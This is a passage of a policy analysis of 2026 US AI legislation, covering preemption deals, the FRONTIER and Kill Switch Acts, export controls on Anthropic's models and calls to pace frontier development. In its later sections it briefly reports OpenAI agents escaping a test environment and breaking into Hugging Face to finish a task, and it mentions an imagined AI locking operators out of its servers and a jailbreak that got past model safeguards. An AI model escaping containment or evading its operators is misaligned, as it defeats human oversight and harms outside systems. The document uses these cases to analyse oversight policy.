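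The White House has helped to draft parts of the bills without endorsing them. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace in *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defense bill because he wants the military spending. Signing it for that reason would be a bargain and would not show that the administration had come to share Congress's view. Nvidia's new openness to export limits looks like acquiescence, since it came days before Huang had to testify.

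### What a lead over China is for

Safety-first advocates and China hawks can both support these bills, but they want to use an American lead differently. Banks wants to win what he calls an AI race with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei supports limiting China's access to chips but also wants mandatory safety testing in the United States. A developer with a two-year lead could spend six months on extra tests and still be ahead, though a hawk might prefer to keep the full two years.

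Some people who worry about AI distrust the controls. Buterin objects that they are based on the idea that "we trust our side, but not the other side", and prefers limits that apply equally to every country. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that China's embassy denounced the bills in July as an "arbitrary disruption" of global supply chains. A government that believes the United States is trying to hold it back may be less willing to discuss common limits on AI.

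However, chip tracking could make such limits easier to enforce. Buterin mentions registering hardware and verifying its location as ways to carry out a temporary worldwide cut in computing power. A hawk who votes for the Chip Security Act to catch smugglers would therefore also help build a tool for slowing AI, both at home and in China.

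## One national rule in exchange for safety duties

In 2026, members of Congress began drafting a bargain that would override state AI laws, as many innovation-first supporters want. Developers would follow one federal rule instead of a growing number of state ones. In return, developers of frontier models would take on binding federal duties, which safety-first advocates want. They would have to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and pay for outside audits. Most safety-first advocates have fought to keep state laws, and many innovation-first supporters have resisted binding federal duties, so the bargain would require larger concessions from both sides than funding safety research would.

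### What each side would gain

Industry's argument is mostly about cost. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131. The group's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on his assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

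At a panel on December 1, 2026, CCIA president Matt Schruers gave the more concrete example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He said small businesses might leave a state where compliance became too difficult.

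His example has little to do with frontier models, however. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois have much the same disclosure requirements, so complying with one takes care of most of the work for the others. If each state's law cost a developer $5 million a year and a stricter federal law cost $20 million, replacing three state laws with the federal one would cost the developer an extra $5 million a year. It would save money only if it expected at least five states to pass such laws. The bargain would mainly protect frontier developers from laws that states haven't written yet.

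In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, makes the safety-first case for a federal law. He points out that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a "barebones" safety framework, and that California has no realistic way to demand a better one. Illinois requires audits, but its law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. The US Commerce Department could set minimum standards for frameworks and auditors. A federal law would also begin the early preparation that his institute recommends.

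He also argues that developers who dislike regulation may still prefer a written law to decisions like the one the Commerce Department made in June 2026. The department used its export control powers in a way that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model from the public, and the company had no established procedure for contesting the decision.

Future state laws are the ones developers most want to preempt and the ones safety-first advocates are most reluctant to give up. Congress rarely passes AI legislation, while states have passed a good deal of it. Bullock thinks the laws states would otherwise enact from 2027 to 2029 matter far more than the ones they already have, because he expects the risks to become harder to deny.

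### Full, time-limited and floor preemption

Preemption clauses affect state rules in different ways. To compare them, suppose a federal law gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while one state already gives them 15 days and another only 24 hours.

Full preemption displaces every state rule on the subject, strict or lenient, with no end date. A single 72-hour deadline for developers nationwide would replace both state deadlines. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would fully preempt state rules on three subjects.

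Time-limited preemption would also remove the state deadlines, but only for a fixed period. When that period ended, states could enforce them again unless Congress renewed the clause. The June 2026 discussion draft of the Great American AI Act set a three-year limit.

Under floor preemption, the federal deadline would replace the 15-day deadline, but the 24-hour deadline would remain in force. Representative Lori Trahan proposed floor preemption for the FRONTIER Act in November.

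The range of subjects a clause covers matters as much as its type. A permanent clause that covers only incident reports may take less power from the states than a three-year clause that covers everything developers do while building a model.

### The ten-year moratorium

The first major attempt at preemption offered safety-first advocates nothing in return. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led an effort to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, as Lennett (2026) recounts in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*. Republicans put a version in a large budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it.

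The margin makes preemption look less popular than it probably was. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, explains that it was easy to unite child safety groups and labor unions against the moratorium because it threatened the state laws each group cared about most. Someone could have voted to remove the moratorium and still have accepted a narrower clause that came with federal safety duties.

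### Ball's and Leicht's deals

A few months after the vote, Dean Ball proposed such an exchange, and Leicht responded a week later in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*. By Leicht's account, one of Ball's main offers was to write SB 53 into federal law. Leicht thought safety-first advocates would want more, because SB 53 was already law in California and seemed in little danger. They would give up other state laws in return for something they already had.

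Leicht suggested adding, at a minimum, light testing of models before release or some basic rules for the companies that build them. In exchange, Congress would override state laws on frontier safety and on some other subjects where conflicting state rules seemed likely to become a burden. He wanted strong but narrow safety duties, with selective preemption that covered more subjects than the duties did.

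This deal would have suited the two negotiating sides better than anyone else. A union that wanted a state law on AI in the workplace might have lost it without getting anything from a federal rule on catastrophic risk. Leicht recognized that safety groups would anger their allies by negotiating, so he recommended that the talks begin in private. He also suggested addressing some of the allies' concerns, such as child safety, in separate federal bills. But the allies would have had to trust Congress to pass those bills, and it had passed very little.

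### Executive Order 14365 and the White House framework

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025 without offering comparable safety duties. Trump called on Congress to bar state AI regulation in the annual defense bill "or pass a separate Bill", according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen replied that Congress should set national protections as a "regulatory floor", a year before Trahan proposed one.

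Congress did neither, and on December 11 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order relies on lawsuits and conditions on federal funding. It set up a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws, and made states with such laws ineligible for some of the money in a $42.5 billion broadband program.

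Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that xAI and the Justice Department then sued over Colorado's AI Act, and that the state's legislators replaced it with a milder law before any court had ruled. The legislators may have had other reasons besides the lawsuits. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement claiming that federal law already displaces laws like Colorado's original act where the two conflict. Alan Butler's group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), responded that the commission lacks the power to override state laws. The order has therefore put pressure on states, but it has not given developers a national rule they can count on.

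The White House's legislative framework of March 20, 2026 asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI that would override state laws imposing "undue burdens". States would keep their zoning powers, their rules for their own use of AI, and their general laws, including those that protect children and consumers. Lennett reports that the framework also called for federal protections for children, for people whose voice or likeness is copied with AI, and for households facing higher energy costs.

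These concessions might win over parents and artists, but they differ from the frontier safety duties Leicht had in mind. The White House also opposed creating a new federal body to write rules for AI in general, preferring existing agencies and industry-led standards. Its offer was more a bargain with the social conservatives and local officials who had helped defeat the moratorium than with safety-first advocates.

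### The draft of June 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan were the first members of Congress to write the exchange out in full. Obernolte had supported the moratorium and then spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Trahan had favored more oversight of AI. She wrote that she changed her mind because of the April announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was unusually good at hacking.

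Their 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, published on June 4, offered safety-first advocates public frameworks, incident reports, licensed auditors, whistleblower protection and $100 million a year for CAISI. For three years, states could not have enforced any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." The transparency and audit duties would have expired at the same time unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Each side would therefore have recovered what it had given up if the arrangement failed.

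Most of the criticism concerned the word "development". The draft defined the term as anything a developer does with a model before deploying it, including choosing what to train it for, adjusting it after training and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. Trahan's office acknowledged that the clause would apply well beyond catastrophic risk. Saxena reports that the office named AB 2013, California's law on training data, and parts of a second California law, on marking AI-generated content.

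Bullock expected courts to go further. He compared the draft to federal meat law, which prevents states from regulating slaughterhouses. California tried to ban the sale of certain pork, but the Supreme Court struck down the ban because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses. Similarly, a state might require businesses that operate chatbots to keep the chatbots from encouraging children to harm themselves. If a business could comply only by having the model retrained, a court might decide that the state was regulating development. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly displace part of a Texas law that forbids building AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material.

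Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that some software and technology trade associations supported the draft, but Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and the other leaders of a House commission on AI said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that the head of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, rejected any preemption of state power over AI. On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, warning that the tech industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", Broadband Breakfast reports. One of them was Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose AI bill the White House had called unfixable.

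The plan also drew complaints from the other direction. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* mentions opposition from industry, labor and civil society groups. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

Bullock called the draft's safety rules the best yet proposed at the federal level, but he thought the preemption clause would make the law as a whole do more harm than good. He recommended a "one-to-one" exchange, in which Congress would displace state rules only on the subjects its own rules covered, namely frontier transparency, audits and incident reports. He predicted that most of the AI safety community would then support the bill or at least stop opposing it.

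### The July clause

Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into eleven bills and introduced the one on frontier models, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on July 23. Its preemption clause, Section 9, is close to what Bullock had asked for. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Its targets include the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. States could still enforce general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for children and rules for their own AI purchases.

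| | June draft | July bill | November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| State rules affected | Any that specifically regulate how developers build AI models | Transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | The July clause, turned into a floor |
| Stricter state rules | Displaced | Displaced | Remain in force |
| Duration | Three years | No end date | Not clear until the full text appears |
| California's training data law (AB 2013) | Displaced | Probably remains in force | Probably remains in force |
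| State laws on children and chatbots | Uncertain | Remain in force | Probably remain in force |
| Obernolte's position | Co-author | Co-author | Has not endorsed it |

AB 2013 probably survives under the July clause because it makes developers describe their training data for reasons that have little to do with catastrophic risk. California's whistleblower protections probably survive too, since the clause covers what a developer discloses and not what an employee reports. Their survival matters because the July bill leaves out the June draft's whistleblower protections. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a web forum post, calls the June protections the best-designed part of that draft. The post notes that anyone could report an incident to the new Under Secretary for AI Security, but an employee who did so might be fired.

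The clause is broader than its headings suggest. The parts on transparency and audits apply only to catastrophic risk, but the part on incident reporting also mentions the "material failure of a safety mitigation" in an AI model, without specifying that the failure must threaten a catastrophe. A state might want to require the developer of a medical AI system to report each time its safeguards failed and it recommended a dangerous dose. Under one reading, the clause would prevent this. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, warned of this sort of problem in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, saying that courts might apply the clause to safety laws for patients and consumers.

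ARI's most practical objection is that the ban on state rules would take effect immediately, while large developers would have a year to publish the frameworks the bill requires. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, California would have to stop enforcing its framework requirement that day, and no federal requirement would replace it until March 1, 2028. The assessments by independent verification organizations would take longer still. Companies might keep following their published frameworks during that year, but nobody could fine them for stopping. Congress could easily fix this by letting each state rule stand until its federal replacement took effect.

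A smaller gap in coverage would be permanent. A developer with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $800 million on AI in three years would fall below the July federal bill's $1 billion spending minimum. SB 53 now requires such a developer to publish and follow a framework. The federal bill would not, and it would prevent California from doing so.

The July clause also has no expiry date, which ARI says would restrict states permanently. The June draft was worse for states in the short term because it covered more subjects, but it would have forced Congress to reconsider after three years. Under the July bill, developers could keep their protection even if the federal rules became outdated and Congress failed to update them.

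### Who changed sides

Bullock's prediction about support for a narrower clause was mostly right. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, had opposed the June draft mainly because it would have stopped states from passing even light rules on AI transparency. The narrower clause in the July bill addressed that objection. Public Knowledge later called the bill the "best proposal (so far)", according to *ICYMI*, a press release from Lori Trahan's office.

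Trahan's office collected other endorsements in *What They're Saying*. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, called the bill "meaningfully better" than the draft but said important problems remained. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on outside audits, called it the strongest federal proposal so far and asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their replacements were ready. Bullock called it the best AI safety bill anyone had introduced anywhere. The office chose favorable quotations, but several include criticism, which makes them more believable.

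The most useful endorsement for an innovation-first reader came from Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation. He liked the bill because it applies a single federal standard to "the handful of companies pushing the frontier" and leaves everyone else alone. Safety-first groups liked the same narrow scope because it left other state laws in place.

The bill's sponsors also have different reasons for supporting it. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, says the bill would let small companies innovate without unnecessary red tape. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, calls the situation a "four-alarm fire" and the bill only a first step. Both can vote for it now, but they would probably disagree about a second step. Permanent preemption makes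 that disagreement more serious, because states couldn't take the second step on these subjects if Congress didn't.

### The November floor

On November 19, after the Democrats won the House, Trahan published an outline of changes to the bill, including floor preemption. Targeted News Service's copy of her announcement refers to "her updated" act and says the full text will come later. Obernolte had not endorsed the changes by the end of the month.

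A floor meets several of ARI's objections. California could keep requiring a framework from the $600 million developer, since that rule is stricter than having none. States could also respond to new dangers without waiting for Congress. Butler wanted something similar, saying at the December panel that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them.

A federal floor is much less attractive to developers than full preemption. In the earlier example, the federal law costs a developer $20 million a year and each state law costs $5 million. If ten states eventually passed laws, the developer would pay $50 million a year without a federal law and $20 million with full preemption. With a floor, it would pay $40 million if four of the ten state laws were stricter than the federal one and so still applied. The floor would probably save less than that $10 million difference, since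 a company that already meets a strict federal rule has little extra to do to meet a weaker state one.

The strictest state might also set the rule for the whole country. A developer usually trains one model for all its American customers, so it can't follow California's training rules only for Californians. Safety-first advocates would welcome California's influence, but a company that had bargained for a single national rule would get only a minimum that states could exceed.

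Someone would also have to decide which laws are "more protective". Suppose the federal rule requires a report within 72 hours of any loss of control, while a state requires one within 24 hours, but only if someone is hurt. A court could decide which law is more protective overall, or combine the state's deadline with the broader federal definition. Developers might spend years in court before they knew which rules applied, and avoiding that sort of uncertainty was one of their main reasons for wanting a federal law.

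The floor therefore leaves Obernolte with little of what he was to gain from the bargain. In July he and Trahan presented the bill as a way to prevent a patchwork of state regulation. Hammond had praised its single federal standard, so Trahan may lose some innovation-first supporters as she gains safety-first ones.

### Companies, the White House and supporters of a halt

Trahan's office quoted nine organizations in support of the July bill, but CCIA was not among them, and neither was any AI developer. OpenAI later supported the audit requirement, but it wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks, a position closer to the July clause than to the November one. Schruers says the goal is a consistent national approach, not preemption itself. A federal floor would not provide that consistency, and even the July clause would leave most of the 131 state laws from 2025 in place, including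 many unrelated to frontier models.

Andreessen Horowitz was also missing from the list, but this doesn't prove that it opposed the bill. Leicht had expected the firm would never have to support a deal in public. It could express mild reservations while telling congressional offices that it was not fighting the bill, much as he thinks accelerationists accepted SB 53.

The White House has asked Congress for broad preemption but has been less clear about what it would give in return. Its letter against Utah's bill suggests that it opposes even light state rules for frontier developers. But the FRONTIER Act would create a new Under Secretary with power to write binding rules, which fits poorly with the administration's preference for existing agencies and voluntary standards. Trump might accept those rules to get broad preemption, but he would have much less reason to accept them if the law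 only set a floor that states could exceed.

People who want to halt AI development have a harder choice. The July clause seems to prohibit states from requiring developers to get approval for a model because of its catastrophic risk, which would permanently rule out state licensing. It does not mention outright state bans on training certain models. The June draft would have blocked both, but only for three years. Supporters of a halt who expect Congress to do nothing would value states' freedom to act more than federal audits. Those who think only the federal government could ever stop a large company might prefer a federal office with experts and legal powers, even a weak one.

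Fiefia's position shows how close some opponents of preemption are to the July bill. At the December panel he said that Washington should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states should keep control of child safety, deepfakes and fraud. The July clause divides responsibility in nearly the same way, but it would also prevent Utah from enforcing much of the frontier bill that Fiefia plans to reintroduce. He said that "three years is a lifetime in AI", but he was still criticizing a three-year freeze that was in the June draft and not in the July bill.

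### Did both camps lose influence?

Leicht wanted a deal before the midterms because he thought both sides' positions would weaken with time. As AI began to affect ordinary people, he argued, politicians would care more about jobs and children than about frontier models. Accelerationists would lose to a public that wanted regulation. Safety-first advocates would gain ground against the accelerationists but lose influence over AI policy as a whole, because their allies would drop frontier safety from a bill whenever it got in the way. He did not expect alarming incidents to change this.

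Leicht has been right about the accelerationists so far, at least in Congress. In 2025 they tried to suspend state AI laws for ten years and offered no safety duties in return. By July 2026 the leading House bill displaced state rules on only three subjects and imposed federal duties on developers, and by November one of its two authors also wanted stricter state laws to survive. If accelerationists had followed Leicht's advice in 2025, they might have got broader preemption in exchange for fewer duties.

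His forecast for safety-first advocates looks weaker. The duties on frontier models became the center of a bipartisan bill instead of a detail that negotiators dropped from someone else's bill. Alarming news helped, too. Trahan credited Mythos for her decision to work with Obernolte. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, had defended the June draft by warning that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" could leave America behind China. In July she defended the new bill by pointing to an AI system that had just escaped from its developer's test environment. She already supported the legislation, but the incident gave her a safety-first argument for it. Leicht also changed his view of what was possible and said that the July bill was "actually worth going for".

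Other evidence fits his forecast better. Data centers attracted more attention than catastrophic risk in the midterms, and Butler told the December panel that voters increasingly connect AI with data centers and surveillance. The bill's sponsors won over groups like Public Knowledge by leaving child safety and consumer protection to the states. If those groups had insisted on federal rules on those issues, Trahan and Obernolte might have had to write a much larger bill or lose supporters.

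Safety-first advocates also have no federal law yet. In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote in December, but neither Fiefia nor Butler expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. A bill not passed before the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027 has to start again. Democrats will control the House then, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. With 56 seats there, Democrats would need at least four Republicans, as well as Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Those Republicans will want something in exchange, and a floor leaves Trahan little preemption to offer them.

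## Slowing, blocking or stopping AI models

On July 23, 2026, the FRONTIER Act reached the House, and two other members introduced a bill on switching off AI models. Each bill would let a cabinet secretary order a company to stop running a model. Innovation-first supporters have more reason to resist these powers than the duties in SB 53, because a company can publish a safety framework and pass an audit without slowing down. The table lists the main proposals from least to most restrictive.

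| Measure | When work would slow or stop | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to be able to shut a model down | When something goes wrong | The developer |
| Emergency order | After a serious incident, or when a catastrophe is imminent | A cabinet secretary |
| Approval before release | Until the model passes a review | A government agency |
| Coordinated slowdown | When risks grow faster than safeguards | Companies and governments together |
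| Halt | Until people can control the systems | Governments |

### A duty to be able to shut a model down

Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who had rejected the June draft of Obernolte and Trahan's bill, wrote the AI Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or fully shut down those systems, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), published by Lieu's office. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) says the bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to train, if a company offering them to others earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

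The bill's supporters give very different reasons for backing it. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, calls it a step towards dealing with the risk of human extinction. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, argues that developers who can stop their own agents will release products faster and win customers in riskier markets. A hospital, for example, might well insist on an off switch before letting an agent order drugs. An accelerationist could accept this commercial argument even if they ignored the one about extinction.

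The duty also looks easy to meet for a model that runs on its developer's own servers. On the evening of June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict two models, and the company had disabled both worldwide by midnight, according to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. SB 1047 contained a similar shutdown duty in 2024, so Lieu and Moran have revived a modest part of a bill that much of the industry fought.

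An off switch works only on copies that the developer controls, not on an open model that people have already downloaded or an agent that has copied itself to someone else's computers. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* opens with an imaginary AI that has changed the passwords on its servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. That scenario is a better reason to put the switch where the model can't reach it than to have no switch. A more practical worry is that hackers could use the switch, which would be dangerous once hospitals and power companies relied on the model.

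### Emergency orders

The Kill Switch Act would also let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown, or a shutdown if milder measures would not be enough. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that the department could act after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. A company that defied an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day.

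Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act before anyone had been hurt, but only against an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a threat of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or use inside the company. A provisional order could rest on a preliminary judgment and would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a fresh finding.

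The section also limits the government. Every order would have to include the reasons for it and state what the company must do to have it lifted. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

These limits help explain why Jay Obernolte, who supported the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, wrote a bill that lets officials suspend a model. The developer may proceed until the government can identify a specific danger, which is close to the innovation-first principle. Safety-first advocates get a power that no federal law clearly provides today. They may still doubt that officials would use it in time, because only the largest developers would have an independent verifier with a duty to warn the secretary, and the secretary could decline to act.

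The two bills also conflict. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but Lieu and Moran's bill would give a similar power to a different department. If Congress wanted to pass both, it would first have to decide which department should have that power.

### The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models

Six weeks before these bills appeared, the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without any such procedure. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with stronger safeguards. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario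 Amodei, to withdraw both models. He refused, arguing that one narrow flaw did not justify withdrawing them.

On June 12 the Commerce Department used export control law to forbid access by any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no way to tell which users were foreign nationals, so it cut off everyone. White House officials at first wanted Anthropic to guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible. Anthropic then blocked the jailbreak, and on June 30 the department lifted the controls but reserved the right to reconsider.

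Lawyers disagreed about whether the department had the power to do this. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the department's legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed to research that casts doubt on whether Congress meant export rules to cover AI models. The R Street Institute, which also favors free markets, said the same jailbreak worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government took no action against.

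The episode changed how other companies behaved. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the White House's request, then released it widely about two weeks later. Lau and colleagues report that a White House official said "no such permission is required or granted". But Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told lawmakers that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the voluntary process, according to S&P Global. Companies therefore have reason to ask permission even though the White House says they don't need it.

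Section 8 might not have kept the models online, since the shutdown lasted 18 days and a provisional order can last 45. But the secretary would normally have had to warn Anthropic and give it a chance to fix the flaw, and would have had to argue that the jailbreak threatened a catastrophe. A future administration might also avoid section 8 by citing a different national security reason for its export controls, since the section covers only imminent catastrophic risk.

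### How far the critics agreed

Dean Ball and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) both condemned the controls, for many of the same reasons. Ball, who had helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026) that abruptly cutting off all foreign use of America's best models made nonsense of the administration's AI export program. ARI's president, Brad Carson, also thought the decision put the country's lead at risk. MacKenzie, in *Trump Admin Blocks Anthropic's Latest AI Model*, quotes him asking for a clear process that treats every company alike.

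Ball's main complaint was that no company could find out what it had to do. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he writes that even the administration didn't know which safeguards would satisfy it, so officials would keep refusing. He calls the catastrophic risks serious, doesn't accuse officials of inventing them, and criticizes people around the administration who had dismissed them. Carson could endorse all of these points, as well as Ball's request in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* that Congress pass a law that puts "real guardrails on both industry and government".

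Carson and Ball differ over what the law should allow. Carson says the government must be able to "even block the deployment of advanced AI models in extraordinary situations". He fears that improvised decisions will let dangerous models through and keep useful ones out. Ball wants licensed private auditors to examine the company as a whole, including how it uses AI to develop more AI, with less weight on each model it releases. He says he is not asking for an AI version of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), though he admires the legal requirement that the agency explain its refusals. In his two essays, he neither asks for an emergency power to block a model nor rules one out.

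Other critics were further apart. The R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* quotes two innovation-first analysts, Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, warning that unexplained controls would make companies slow to release new models. The progressive Center for American Progress objected to a secret licensing system that was voluntary "in name only". Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, whose writer has supported every serious attempt to make AI oversight reviewable, called the shutdown reckless.

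The critics could probably all agree that officials should publish their standards, give reasons, treat companies equally and answer to a court. These requirements are specific enough to write into a bill, and Obernolte and Trahan wrote several into section 8. But they cover only how the government uses a power to block models. People can object to an arbitrary order whether they want the government to have a strong blocking power or none. The critics have not agreed on whether it should have that power, or how dangerous a model must be before officials may use it.

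Anthropic, the company hurt by the controls, wants governments to have such a power. Earlier in June, Amodei had published a legislative proposal that would let governments block high-risk releases of frontier models after third-party testing. After the shutdown, the company repeated that government should be able to stop unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process.

### Approval before release

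Amodei's proposal is a form of what scholars call approval regulation. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, define it as a system in which a company must run certain tests and the government decides whether to license the product based at least partly on the results. *Check Before Launch*, from the center-left think tank Third Way, calls for mandatory vetting of this kind, with models that fail barred from sale.

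Innovation-first support mostly ends at measures that slow, block or stop AI models. An emergency order stops a company because officials have found a danger, while an approval requirement makes every company wait, even if there is no danger. Suppose a new model earns $100 million a week until rivals catch up. If every model needed a 30-day review, each review would cost the developer about $430 million. A 45-day emergency order would cost about $640 million, but if the government issued one for one in 50 models, the average cost would be about $13 million per model.

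The example somewhat overstates the harm, because a review that delayed every company equally would also delay the rivals. But Ball's account of the industry suggests the problem is real. He says developers earn back much of what they spend on a model in the few months after its release, before competition pushes prices down. He also argues that companies learn to improve safeguards partly by watching large numbers of people use their models, so a delay can hold back some safety improvements as well as reduce revenue.

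The Cato Institute adds that an approval agency would probably come to serve the companies it regulates and punish those that politicians dislike. The June controls make this fear more credible, because Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon when the Commerce Department acted. But the controls also weaken the case for having no approval law, because under a statute with published tests, Anthropic would at least have known before the launch what it had to prove.

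Safety-first advocates reply that an emergency order may come too late, especially for an open model. They are right, and this makes the case for approval strongest for open models. Requiring approval would also hurt most there, since many innovation-first supporters want open models above all.

Carpenter and Ezell warn that approval rules copied unchanged from other industries would fit frontier AI badly. A drug stays the same after the FDA approves it, but Ball expects that a model's weights may one day change every hour and differ for every user. An agency would then have to decide which changes needed a new approval. Ball's alternative is to certify the company. He suggests that government could require certification to work in the field, or reward it with legal protection or contracts. Compulsory certification would also be a license, and losing it might stop everything a company does,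 but the requirement would not delay each release.

### What people concluded from the attack on Hugging Face

In an August article, *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (2026), Lieu drew three lessons from the July break-in by OpenAI's agents: advanced models will do almost anything to finish a task, an environment built to contain one failed, and the agents caused this trouble without malice, so a person with bad intentions could do worse. He also thought the June controls showed that government needed its powers in advance, because "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure."

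Supporters of open models saw a case for open defensive tools. A group of watchdog organizations asked Congress to investigate. The White House kept working on its voluntary standards, and had reportedly been considering an independent industry regulator even before OpenAI admitted responsibility.

Each group therefore found support for something it already wanted. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI's announcement, so they had probably begun writing it earlier. OpenAI's position changed more, since it later asked California for stricter rules and accepted compulsory outside assessments. Charlie Bullock, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI*, thought opinion in Congress had been shifting for some months. He wrote that, not long before, a bipartisan bill as good as the FRONTIER Act would have been "a pipe dream".

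The Kill Switch Act probably would not have applied to the attack that its sponsors cite. It covers systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Section 8 also covers models inside a company, but the Commerce Department would have needed evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and for several days OpenAI did not know that its agents had escaped. Lieu and Moran could close the gap by covering any test that affects outside computers. That would also reassure developers that they could still provoke bad behavior in a properly sealed test.

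### Calls to pace the frontier

A week after OpenAI's announcement, more than 1,100 researchers and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI asked the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Lau and colleagues, they wanted governments to be able to "buy time to address emerging risks" if AI systems became too powerful to manage safely, but they did not ask for a pause.

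The signatories' request makes sense because a company that slows down alone may fall behind. Suppose two companies would each like three more months to test a model, but the one that releases first will take $5 billion of business from the other. Even if neither is reckless, both will hurry unless each can check that the other is waiting. A promise to wait won't solve this if nobody can verify it. The tools the signatories asked for would have to make that checking possible, both between companies and across borders.

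On September 12 Amodei made a similar case in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, having the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and having countries cooperate. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". The two companies' promises to admit evaluators do not themselves slow development, though they may help people decide whether to slow down.

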